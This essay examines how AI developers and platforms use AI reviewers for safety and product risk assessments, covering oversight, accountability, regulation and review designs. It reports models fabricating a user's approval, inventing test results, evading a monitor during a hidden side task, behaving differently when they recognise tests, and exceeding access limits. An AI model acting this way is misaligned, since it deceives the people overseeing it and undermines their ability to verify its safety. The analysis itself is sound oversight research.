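At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need explicit approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

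Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is less clear about who approves a model. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk do so, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Either way, a named executive decides after people from several disciplines review the model. This process involves far more human attention than most changes to Meta's apps now get, which is reasonable because the framework covers catastrophes such as biological attacks.

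OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves the decision to the company's chief executive or someone he designates, with advice from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case for any model that has reached a dangerous level of ability.

These executives can't read the raw evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate evidence about their successors' safety. It recommends very high standards of evidence once models can automate AI research, partly because models might by then do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level of capability. But its models already produce and score a large share of the evidence, so some of that caution seems warranted now.

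### Too much for people to read

The main reason to use models is the volume of text. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts for this assessment, while the tests generated tens of thousands. One person would need about six months to read the 4,100 audit sessions alone, at 15 minutes each, and Anthropic ran the audit on several models to compare them.

The case for using AI reviewers is stronger when the behaviour they look for is rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring of its employees' use of Fable 5.1 found a few kinds of misconduct, each in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. People reading a small random sample of responses would probably miss something that rare. They would need to read at least 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing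 one example of a given kind.

Models can also examine things that a transcript doesn't show. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its new version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run the game. A careful person could have worked that out from the transcript, but the tool's output also suggested that the model knew it was making the result up. These translations are a model's interpretation, so they are weaker evidence than the transcript.

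The monitoring figures don't include misconduct that the monitor missed. To test how well the monitor, Opus 4.8, catches hidden misconduct, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task during ordinary computer work. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 hid best, it completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and in about 22% of attempts it did so undetected, so the monitor missed roughly two in five of the completed tasks. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model hardest to catch, so the monitor probably does better in ordinary use. Still, if a model is trying to avoid detection, an absence of reports from the monitor is only moderately reassuring.

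### Marking a relative's work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own work, or the work of related models, more favourably than it deserves. This bias could lead an AI reviewer to mark a failed safety test as a pass.

Anthropic tested whether models favour Claude when they grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. The models graded the same transcript under two labels, one attributing it to Claude and the other to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient when the transcript was attributed to Claude, by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

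A bias that small would rarely change the verdict on a single transcript. It also matters less in an audit that compares Claude models with one another, because equal leniency toward all of them cancels out. The judge in this audit, Mythos 5, gave its own behaviour a worse overall score than that of either Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, which would be unlikely if it strongly favoured itself.

However, the test measured only the effect of the label. A model might also prefer work that resembles its own, even without knowing who wrote it. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Anthropic's test couldn't detect this preference because it only compared scores for the same transcript under different labels. A better check would be to have people and several companies' models grade the same unlabelled transcripts, and see whether Claude graders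 are more lenient toward Claude than the other graders are.

### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, even a perfect grader can underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. A grader that scores every transcript correctly will report misbehaviour in only 0.8% of tests. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 4%.

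Park's *OpenAI’s Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. Astra may not have changed its behaviour in all of those samples, but OpenAI (2026) names test awareness as a limit on what its alignment results can show. Park also reports that Astra's internal reasoning is much less legible than its predecessor's, which makes it harder for any grader to tell why the model behaved well.

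One of Astra's best results is hard to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. A model could score 0% because it respects limits or because it recognises that it is being tested. The fall from 48% is good news if Astra behaves the same way on real tasks, but the score alone can't establish that.

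During one phase of training, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to check whether Mythos 5.1 wrote about being graded when nothing in its instructions mentioned a grader. At the start of the phase, Mythos 5.1 did so in most of the longer coding tasks. In tasks related to alignment, the rate was around 5% by the end.

These rates leave out anything the model didn't write down. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 over many months, and the model repeatedly encouraged the user to turn to friends and a therapist. The tool for translating internal activity suggested that the model regarded the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. A judge reading only the transcript would give the model full marks. The model might have treated a real user just as well.

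Test awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is. Anthropic found cases where Mythos 5.1 seemed to believe that a situation was fake and took a forbidden action. It might have refused if it had thought the consequences were real. So even a developer that knows its model often recognises tests can't correct for this by adjusting the results in one direction.

### Blind spots in the family

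The research on correlated errors found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so their mistakes may overlap more. Anthropic does not publish a figure for this overlap.

An episode in the Mythos 5.1 system card suggests how a fault shared by a model and its AI reviewer could survive review. Some training tasks that involved operating a computer showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it the login details, and rewarded it for guessing them. Anthropic built a separate test, in which every released Claude model it tested tried to guess or obtain login details every time. A reviewer from the same family might see this as an ordinary way to complete a task.

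Vaid's AI reviewer caught almost every cheat by agents running on the same model, so sharing a model doesn't always make a reviewer miss cheating. Clear instructions may matter more than which model the reviewer runs on.

People discovered the login problem by reading training records. Anthropic had already tested the tasks for loopholes, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them, and it hadn't rechecked older tasks after improving its methods. A full audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them. It has since found that older models catch more loopholes when given more computing time, which would make them more useful for checking a stronger successor.

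### What outside evaluators can check

Outside evaluators run tests the developer didn't think of. One of Anthropic's partners ran thousands of trials in which Fable 5.1 worked in a restricted environment, and in one of them the model read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model hadn't tried to hide what it did and had changed nothing outside the test.

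Anthropic's own tests had missed the behaviour in both models. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low, based on an automated assessment. Outside evaluators also caught more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". An outside finding can therefore change a developer's view of all its models.

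Other outside work depends much more on the developer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on its background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran three tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks.

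METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. It suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. But it said its assessment was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Even an accurate list of 212 scores can omit a test on which the model did something alarming. METR's own tests give some protection against that, but three tests can cover only a small part of what a model might do.

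Evaluators who run everything themselves still rely on the developer's systems. Gray Swan, a security company, tested several Claude models with extended reasoning supposedly switched off. Anthropic had changed a default setting so that newer models used extended reasoning unless the tester explicitly disabled it. As a result, results in earlier system cards were mislabeled, an error that Gray Swan itself found. Evaluators need some way to confirm which version of a model they are testing and how the developer has configured it, because a default setting can accidentally mislead even a specialist firm.

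Anthropic's policy also provides for a fuller outside review, in which experts with no financial interest in the company read a nearly unredacted version of its risk report and publish their criticisms. The review is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and they have 30 days to comment. By the time they receive it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

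## Who answers for a launch that an AI approved?

When an AI reviewer approves a change to an app, it can be hard to find anyone who made the decision. Anthropic's model releases don't have this problem because named executives approve them.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It does little good unless they also had the power to decide differently. An expert who read a proposal and could refuse it had at least some ability to explain the decision, power over it and exposure to its consequences. When an AI does the first review, these tend to be split among different people, and regulators have mostly responded by asking for someone to be named on the record.

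### Explaining, stopping and paying

Suppose an AI reviewer automatically approved the feature that suggests contacts partly by which phones have shared a wi-fi network. After the launch, two patients at an addiction clinic saw each other's names, and one of them lost her job because of it. A regulator asks the company why it approved the feature.

| | Can they explain the approval? | Could they have stopped the launch? | Do they bear the consequences? |
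|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Only the answers on the form | Yes | Perhaps, at the next performance review |
| AI reviewer | It can produce reasons, which may be wrong | Yes | No |
| Expert who oversees the AI | Only how the system works in general | Only by choosing to look at it in time | Perhaps |
| Chief executive | Only what others report | Yes, but never heard of it | Mostly through the company's fines and reputation |
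| The patients | No | No | Yes |

The product manager could have stopped the launch but didn't know about the danger, and the expert who would probably have recognised it never saw the proposal.

The company could ask the AI reviewer why it approved the launch, but the answer may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but saved copies of the form and instructions, with a record of the model version, are better evidence than an explanation the AI writes afterwards.

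Most discussion of human oversight concerns the person operating the AI. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that this focus neglects the people a decision affects, who need to be able to question and reshape it. Ji discusses areas such as careers and access to services, but the point applies more strongly to product launches, because users rarely know that a review took place.

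### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the people in automated systems to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. A person becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argued that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

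A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is closer to product review. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be watching, but a programme was streaming on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly, and lacking adequate safeguards against automation complacency. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

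The case also supports a good reply to Elish, which is that the person in the crumple zone may really have done something wrong. Vasquez could have watched the road, and blaming her for that is compatible with blaming Uber more. The flight simulation experiments make it predictable that some people in her position won't watch, and Uber was better placed than any one driver to plan for that.

Elish worked from case studies, so she can't say how often blame is misplaced. I expect that in a large company, it is more common for no individual to take any blame.

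Facebook alone paid the $5 billion penalty in its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the deal, objected partly because it released the company's officers and directors from claims.

In an automated product review, the blame for a harmful launch may fall on one person or on no one. If the harm is small, the company may blame the product manager who confirmed that the feature met every requirement. If the harm is large, the manager can point to the AI's list of requirements, the experts can point to the manager's answers, and the company can call it a process failure.

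### When oversight makes a bad system respectable

Ben Green's objection is to the rules that put a person there in the first place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies let governments use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person oversees it.
2. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting and overruling the algorithm's bad advice.
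3. So the oversight gives little protection.
4. It still reassures the public, which helps agencies adopt flawed systems and lets them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

Step 2 is too pessimistic as a general claim. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read every mammogram and the programme found more cancers than before. But that radiologist could look at the image itself. The trial also measured the results, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. The objection therefore weakens his case against human oversight but not his remedy.

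More seriously, somebody has to read the agency's justification, and that review can become a formality too. His remedy also depends on democratic control, which companies aren't subject to. A regulator would have to stand in for the public, and it would see only the information it asked for.

Step 4 is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have dropped without the promise of oversight. Meta has answered criticism of its automation by pointing to its experts. Green would ask Meta how many bad decisions those experts catch.

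### What the law requires of people

US law on Meta's reviews comes mainly from two Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders. The first, from 2012, required Facebook to name employees responsible for a privacy programme and to have an outsider assess the programme every two years. The FTC later accused the company of breaking that order, which led to a 2019 settlement and a stricter order.

Under the newer order, the company must review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy before introducing it, and document its decisions. The order doesn't expressly require a person to do the review, but it is much more specific about people higher up. Compliance officers answer to an independent committee of the board, and only that committee can remove them. They and the chief executive must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and a false certification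 exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. The outside assessor must gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on management's assertions.

So the chief executive certifies the programme, not any particular launch. He could truthfully certify that the programme complied even if it had approved the wi-fi feature. The order also covers only privacy, which leaves out the spread of violent content and most risks to children.

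The EU's Digital Services Act covers more kinds of harm but fewer launches. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and fundamental rights, once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also have an independent compliance function that includes qualified officers with enough authority and resources, and its head must report directly to the company's management body. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. A company can use AI to write the assessment, but it remains responsible for meeting these duties.

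The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws to mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

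An AI reviewer for app launches would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act's high-risk list includes AI for choosing job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, but not for assessing a company's own product changes. The rules also aren't in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Making people aware of automation errors may not achieve much either, since training about these errors did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

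The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to make "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services, and that children will encounter harmful content. Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) adds that companies should review these assessments at least once a year and must update them before any significant change to a service's design or operation. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Senior managers can be prosecuted for some failures, such as those involving information Ofcom has demanded, but signing a risk assessment doesn't by itself make someone liable for every harm that wasn't predicted in it.

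### The British dispute

On 6 June 2025, a week after NPR reported Meta's plans, a group of British charities and campaigners wrote to Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes. The group included the suicide-prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, the children's charity NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety lead. Their letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025), asked Ofcom to state publicly that risk assessments "wholly or predominantly produced through automation" would not normally count as suitable and sufficient.

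They also argued that Meta might have to assess the risks of replacing expert reviewers with AI, because the Act requires risk assessments to consider a company's governance and the replacement changes that governance.

The letter treated two kinds of assessment as one. NPR's documents were about Meta's reviews of individual product changes, whereas the Act requires an assessment of each service. But when a change is significant, the company has to update the service's assessment. If an AI reviewer wrongly classes such a change as minor, nobody may realise that this legal duty applies.

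The request has some merit, because the word "normally" would have left Meta free to show that its automated assessments were good, which is close to Green's remedy. But the request would have been hard to apply. If an AI drafts 50 pages and an expert spends two hours editing them, it isn't obvious whether automation "predominantly" produced the result. Companies might have responded by having a person change a few words.

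According to *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025), Ofcom said it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved a risk assessment must sign it. Ofcom's reply does not specify how much of the work an AI may do, so someone who accepts an AI's draft without changing it can still sign as the person who completed it.

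That September, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) wrote again, after the news about Meta's guidelines for chatbot conversations with children. Companies had to complete suitable and sufficient assessments by 24 July, and the charity pointed out that policies Meta now called a mistake had apparently stayed in force for several weeks after that date. This is awkward for Meta, but it also complicates the campaigners' case against automation, because people had approved those guidelines.

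### Sixty-nine missing names

Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments*, published in December 2025, analyses 104 records from the first year of assessments and asks for better evidence, fuller analysis of how features create risk, and proper governance. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, in 69 of the 104 records the company hadn't named the person responsible for the assessment. Ofcom's guidance treats a name as necessary to meet the Act's record-keeping duties. *What can we learn*, by another law firm, Wiggin, describes the unnamed person as the one responsible for online safety at the company.

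Ofcom's figure covers record-keeping in general. It can't show the effect of AI because it doesn't separate assessments that AI helped to write from those it didn't, and there is no earlier year to compare. A company can also have someone in charge and forget to record the name. The 104 records came from companies that Ofcom chose to ask, so the share might differ at other companies.

The risk assessment records kept under the Online Safety Act are a poor starting point for a system that relies on signatures. According to Katten's *New year new risk assessment*, many of them failed to explain how the company would assess new features, which is the part of the Act closest to product risk review. The assessments also tended to be reassuring. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) describes a major platform that rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. No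 service rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025).

Ofcom has since pressed companies on the quality of their assessments. In April 2026 it said it had raised serious concerns with 11 platforms, all of which sent revised assessments or further information. Because of its revised assessment, Snapchat will have to adopt a broader range of safety measures. Ofcom also ordered 30 companies to submit their second-year assessments, covering 43 services, by 31 July 2026. It expects that some of the most widely used services will have to publish summaries of theirs.

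Ofcom's announcements of December and April don't take up the campaigners' request about automation, and its general policy leans against it. In its AI strategy, Ofcom (2026) describes its rules as broadly technology-neutral. Companies may use AI without asking permission, provided they are confident they can do so responsibly. A bad assessment is therefore unacceptable whether a person or an AI wrote it. This principle is reasonable, but it works only if Ofcom can recognise a bad assessment from the document, and a fluent AI draft that omits a serious risk may look better than a clumsy human one that includes it.

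### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments concern AI models instead of apps. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Reports in December name SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired.

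The companies promised internal controls, enough power for the staff who oversee those controls, outside assessment, and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was only a start.

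The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they then agreed:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | End of December 2026 |
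| A published plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards for those controls, in force | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent board members check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is even less certain, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for it. According to the same statement, the controls should stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. Such access is a serious danger, but an auditor looking for it would have no reason to examine how Meta reviews changes to Instagram.

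Under the FTC's order on Facebook, the assessor has to test the evidence independently, and executives face penalties for certifying falsely. Audits under the Accord might be just as thorough, but that will depend on what each company asks its auditor to do and lets the auditor see. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, as Duball reports. The case for the Accord is that it can start now, while Congress is deadlocked over legislation.

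### What makes a signature mean something

Ofcom wants signatures and the FTC wants certifications, so it matters what a signature is worth. A useful test is whether the signer would have withheld it if the launch was harmful. For that to happen, four things have to go right in turn:

- **Information:** evidence of the danger has to be in the material the signer receives.
- **Time:** the signer has to be able to reach that evidence and think about it.
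- **Competence:** the signer has to recognise what it means.
- **Authority:** the signer has to be able to refuse, and the refusal has to hold.

If *i*, *t*, *c* and *a* are the chances of each step succeeding when the earlier ones have, the signature stops a share of harmful launches equal to

*i* × *t* × *c* × *a*.

Suppose evidence of the danger is available for 80% of harmful launches, and the signer has time to review it in 50% of those cases, recognises the danger in 75% of the cases they review, and successfully refuses the launch in 90% of the cases where they recognise it. The signer would then stop 27% of harmful launches, even though three of the four rates are at least 75%.

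| What the company fixes completely | Harmful launches stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| Authority | 30% |
| Information | 34% |
| Competence | 36% |
| Time | 54% |

The numbers are invented, but because the conditions are multiplied together, improving the weakest one helps most whatever the numbers are. If any condition is missing, the signature is worthless however good the others are.

The laws described here mention competence, authority and resources, but none sets a minimum time for each case. If one person working 160 hours a month had to sign for all 1,800 of Meta's monthly reviews, they would have just over five minutes for each.

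The signer lacks information when they see only the team's answers and the AI's summary of them. In the wi-fi case, *i* is close to zero, so even an expert with plenty of time would approve the launch. Competence includes knowing both the subject and what the AI reviewer tends to miss. Authority requires more than the formal power to reject a launch. A product manager can stop her own launch, but she is a poor choice of signatory if her bonus depends on shipping it. An expert also has little authority if a senior executive routinely overturns their refusals.

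These four conditions are a minimum. A signer who has all of them may still not check the AI's assessment, because people check less once a machine has judged. Making the signer bear some of the consequences gives them a reason to check. But punishing someone who lacked the information or the time creates a moral crumple zone, so a company should provide the four conditions before it attaches a penalty to the signature.

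When an AI approves a launch by itself, nobody signs off on that launch, but someone can still take responsibility for the approval system, including the rule that routes cases, the threshold for approval and the size of the audits. That person doesn't need to read about each feature, but they do need the rate of false approvals, an account of which harms the audits could have missed, and the power to switch automatic approval off. Meta hasn't published its rate of false approvals, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the company is in a position to take that responsibility.

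## Which review designs keep people alert and responsible?

A reviewer's signature means little unless the reviewer has information, time, competence, authority and a reason to check. Each design below is meant to provide at least one of these. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of them in product risk review, so the evidence comes mostly from online experiments, flight simulators and airports.

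| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer | Following wrong advice | Tested elsewhere, mixed results |
| The AI explains its advice | Following wrong advice | Tested elsewhere, often no help |
| Reviewers answer for their accuracy | Not bothering to check | Tested elsewhere, mixed results |
| Seeded test cases | Missing rare faults | Tested elsewhere, in part |
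| People review some cases without AI | Lost skill, unnoticed omissions | Only argued for |
| The AI can escalate cases but not clear them | False approvals that nobody sees | Tested elsewhere, in breast screening |
| Routing uses evidence the product team doesn't control | Wrong or missing answers on a form | Only argued for |
| Limits on caseload | Rushed reviews | Only argued for, with indirect support |
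| Independent reviewers can delay a launch | Pressure to approve | Only argued for |
| Incidents go back to the original review | Never learning about false approvals | Only argued for |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a commit-first review, the reviewer records their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and can then revise it. A reviewer who has already written down three risks may notice that the AI listed only two.

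Many real systems show people the algorithm's judgement before they make their own. In Catalonia, officials see an algorithm's rating of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that they disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend.

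*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. The study asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the advice.

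| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Prompt to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The prompts undid a little under half of the damage from wrong advice. They didn't significantly improve overall accuracy and, judging from the figures, people's accuracy fell by roughly five percentage points on the questions the AI got right. That loss could still be acceptable in a product review if the prompts prevent false approvals.

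The three prompts worked about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer commit-first review to a 30-second wait. People found the prompts more complex to use, and the more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its reviewers prefer may therefore get the least protection against the AI's mistakes. The prompts also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

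Agudo and colleagues tested commit-first review. They had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

People who gave their own answer first could revise it after seeing the AI's, but only 43% finished with the right one. That wasn't significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

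Few people adopted the wrong answer. In the group that judged first, 10 of 74 did, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The disagreement seems to have led them to hedge. A product reviewer might hedge similarly by approving a launch with a few weak conditions.

People's first judgements were valuable, but they lost much of that value by revising them. A company could preserve it by locking the reviewer's first answer and sending serious disagreements to a second person. Agudo and colleagues didn't test this, and they describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen whose results were more favourable to simple revision. The most accurate group in that experiment judged first and then saw an algorithm's assessment.

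Recording the reviewer's confidence as well would help the second person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but a reviewer who is sure a feature is safe may dismiss a valid warning.

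Pauses take less effort than a full first judgement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced ten-second pause reduced inappropriate reliance when people's trust in the AI was high, whereas a message that the AI was thinking did not. Ten seconds might be enough for a short question, but it is hardly enough for a product proposal. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too many interruptions can increase mental load and make performance worse.

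### Research and explanations

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers can miss an AI's errors even when they have time to look things up. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

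After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that when people found support for any of GPT-4's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. A product reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming the AI's claim that a feature has a block button and then feeling reassured about the whole launch.

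These people had all committed to an answer first, but most knew little about the subjects, so their answers were probably close to guesses. This suggests that in a commit-first review, the reviewer should do the research before seeing the AI's assessment, because recording a quick hunch may not be enough protection.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. A newer model might write better questions, but if an AI reviewer overlooks a problem, the checks it suggests may overlook it too.

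Explanations, which are meant to let people check the AI's reasons and reject bad ones, have a similar weakness. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of the AI's competence and relied on the AI more. Their own experiment can't show this, because everyone who got the AI's advice also got an explanation.

An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the advice easier to check. A reviewer can check "This feature reads the names of nearby wi-fi networks at line 212" in seconds, whereas "This feature is low-risk because it collects no sensitive data" is mainly reassurance.

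Arguments against the AI's own conclusion may be even more useful. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a model about two possible answers, after showing half of them the model's arguments for both. This didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who had seen both arguments did better when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Still, a company could easily ask its AI reviewer for the best case against every launch the AI recommends approving.

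### Answering for accuracy

Accountability could give reviewers a reason to do this work, because they would know before starting a review that someone may ask them to justify their decision.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Training had reduced only commission errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable.

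Professionals may respond less to accountability than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. An experimenter's questions might add little for pilots, who already have strong reasons to be careful. Product reviewers usually have weaker reasons and might respond more like the students.

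It also matters whom reviewers answer to. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites research showing that accountability usually works best when people expect it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) points out that people who know those views may make worse decisions because they try to anticipate what the audience wants. A reviewer who has to justify every delay to the head of the product division can easily guess that the head would prefer approval.

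It would be better if someone outside that division picked a few reviews at random each month and asked the reviewers to explain them, both approvals and refusals. This would take perhaps an hour per case. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, so the company would have to watch for the conversations becoming routine.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is riskier. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI, but static ones led people to chase the reward at the expense of performance. A company that paid reviewers for every objection would get many trivial ones, and judging reviewers by the number of cases they closed would make them accountable for speed.

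### Seeded test cases

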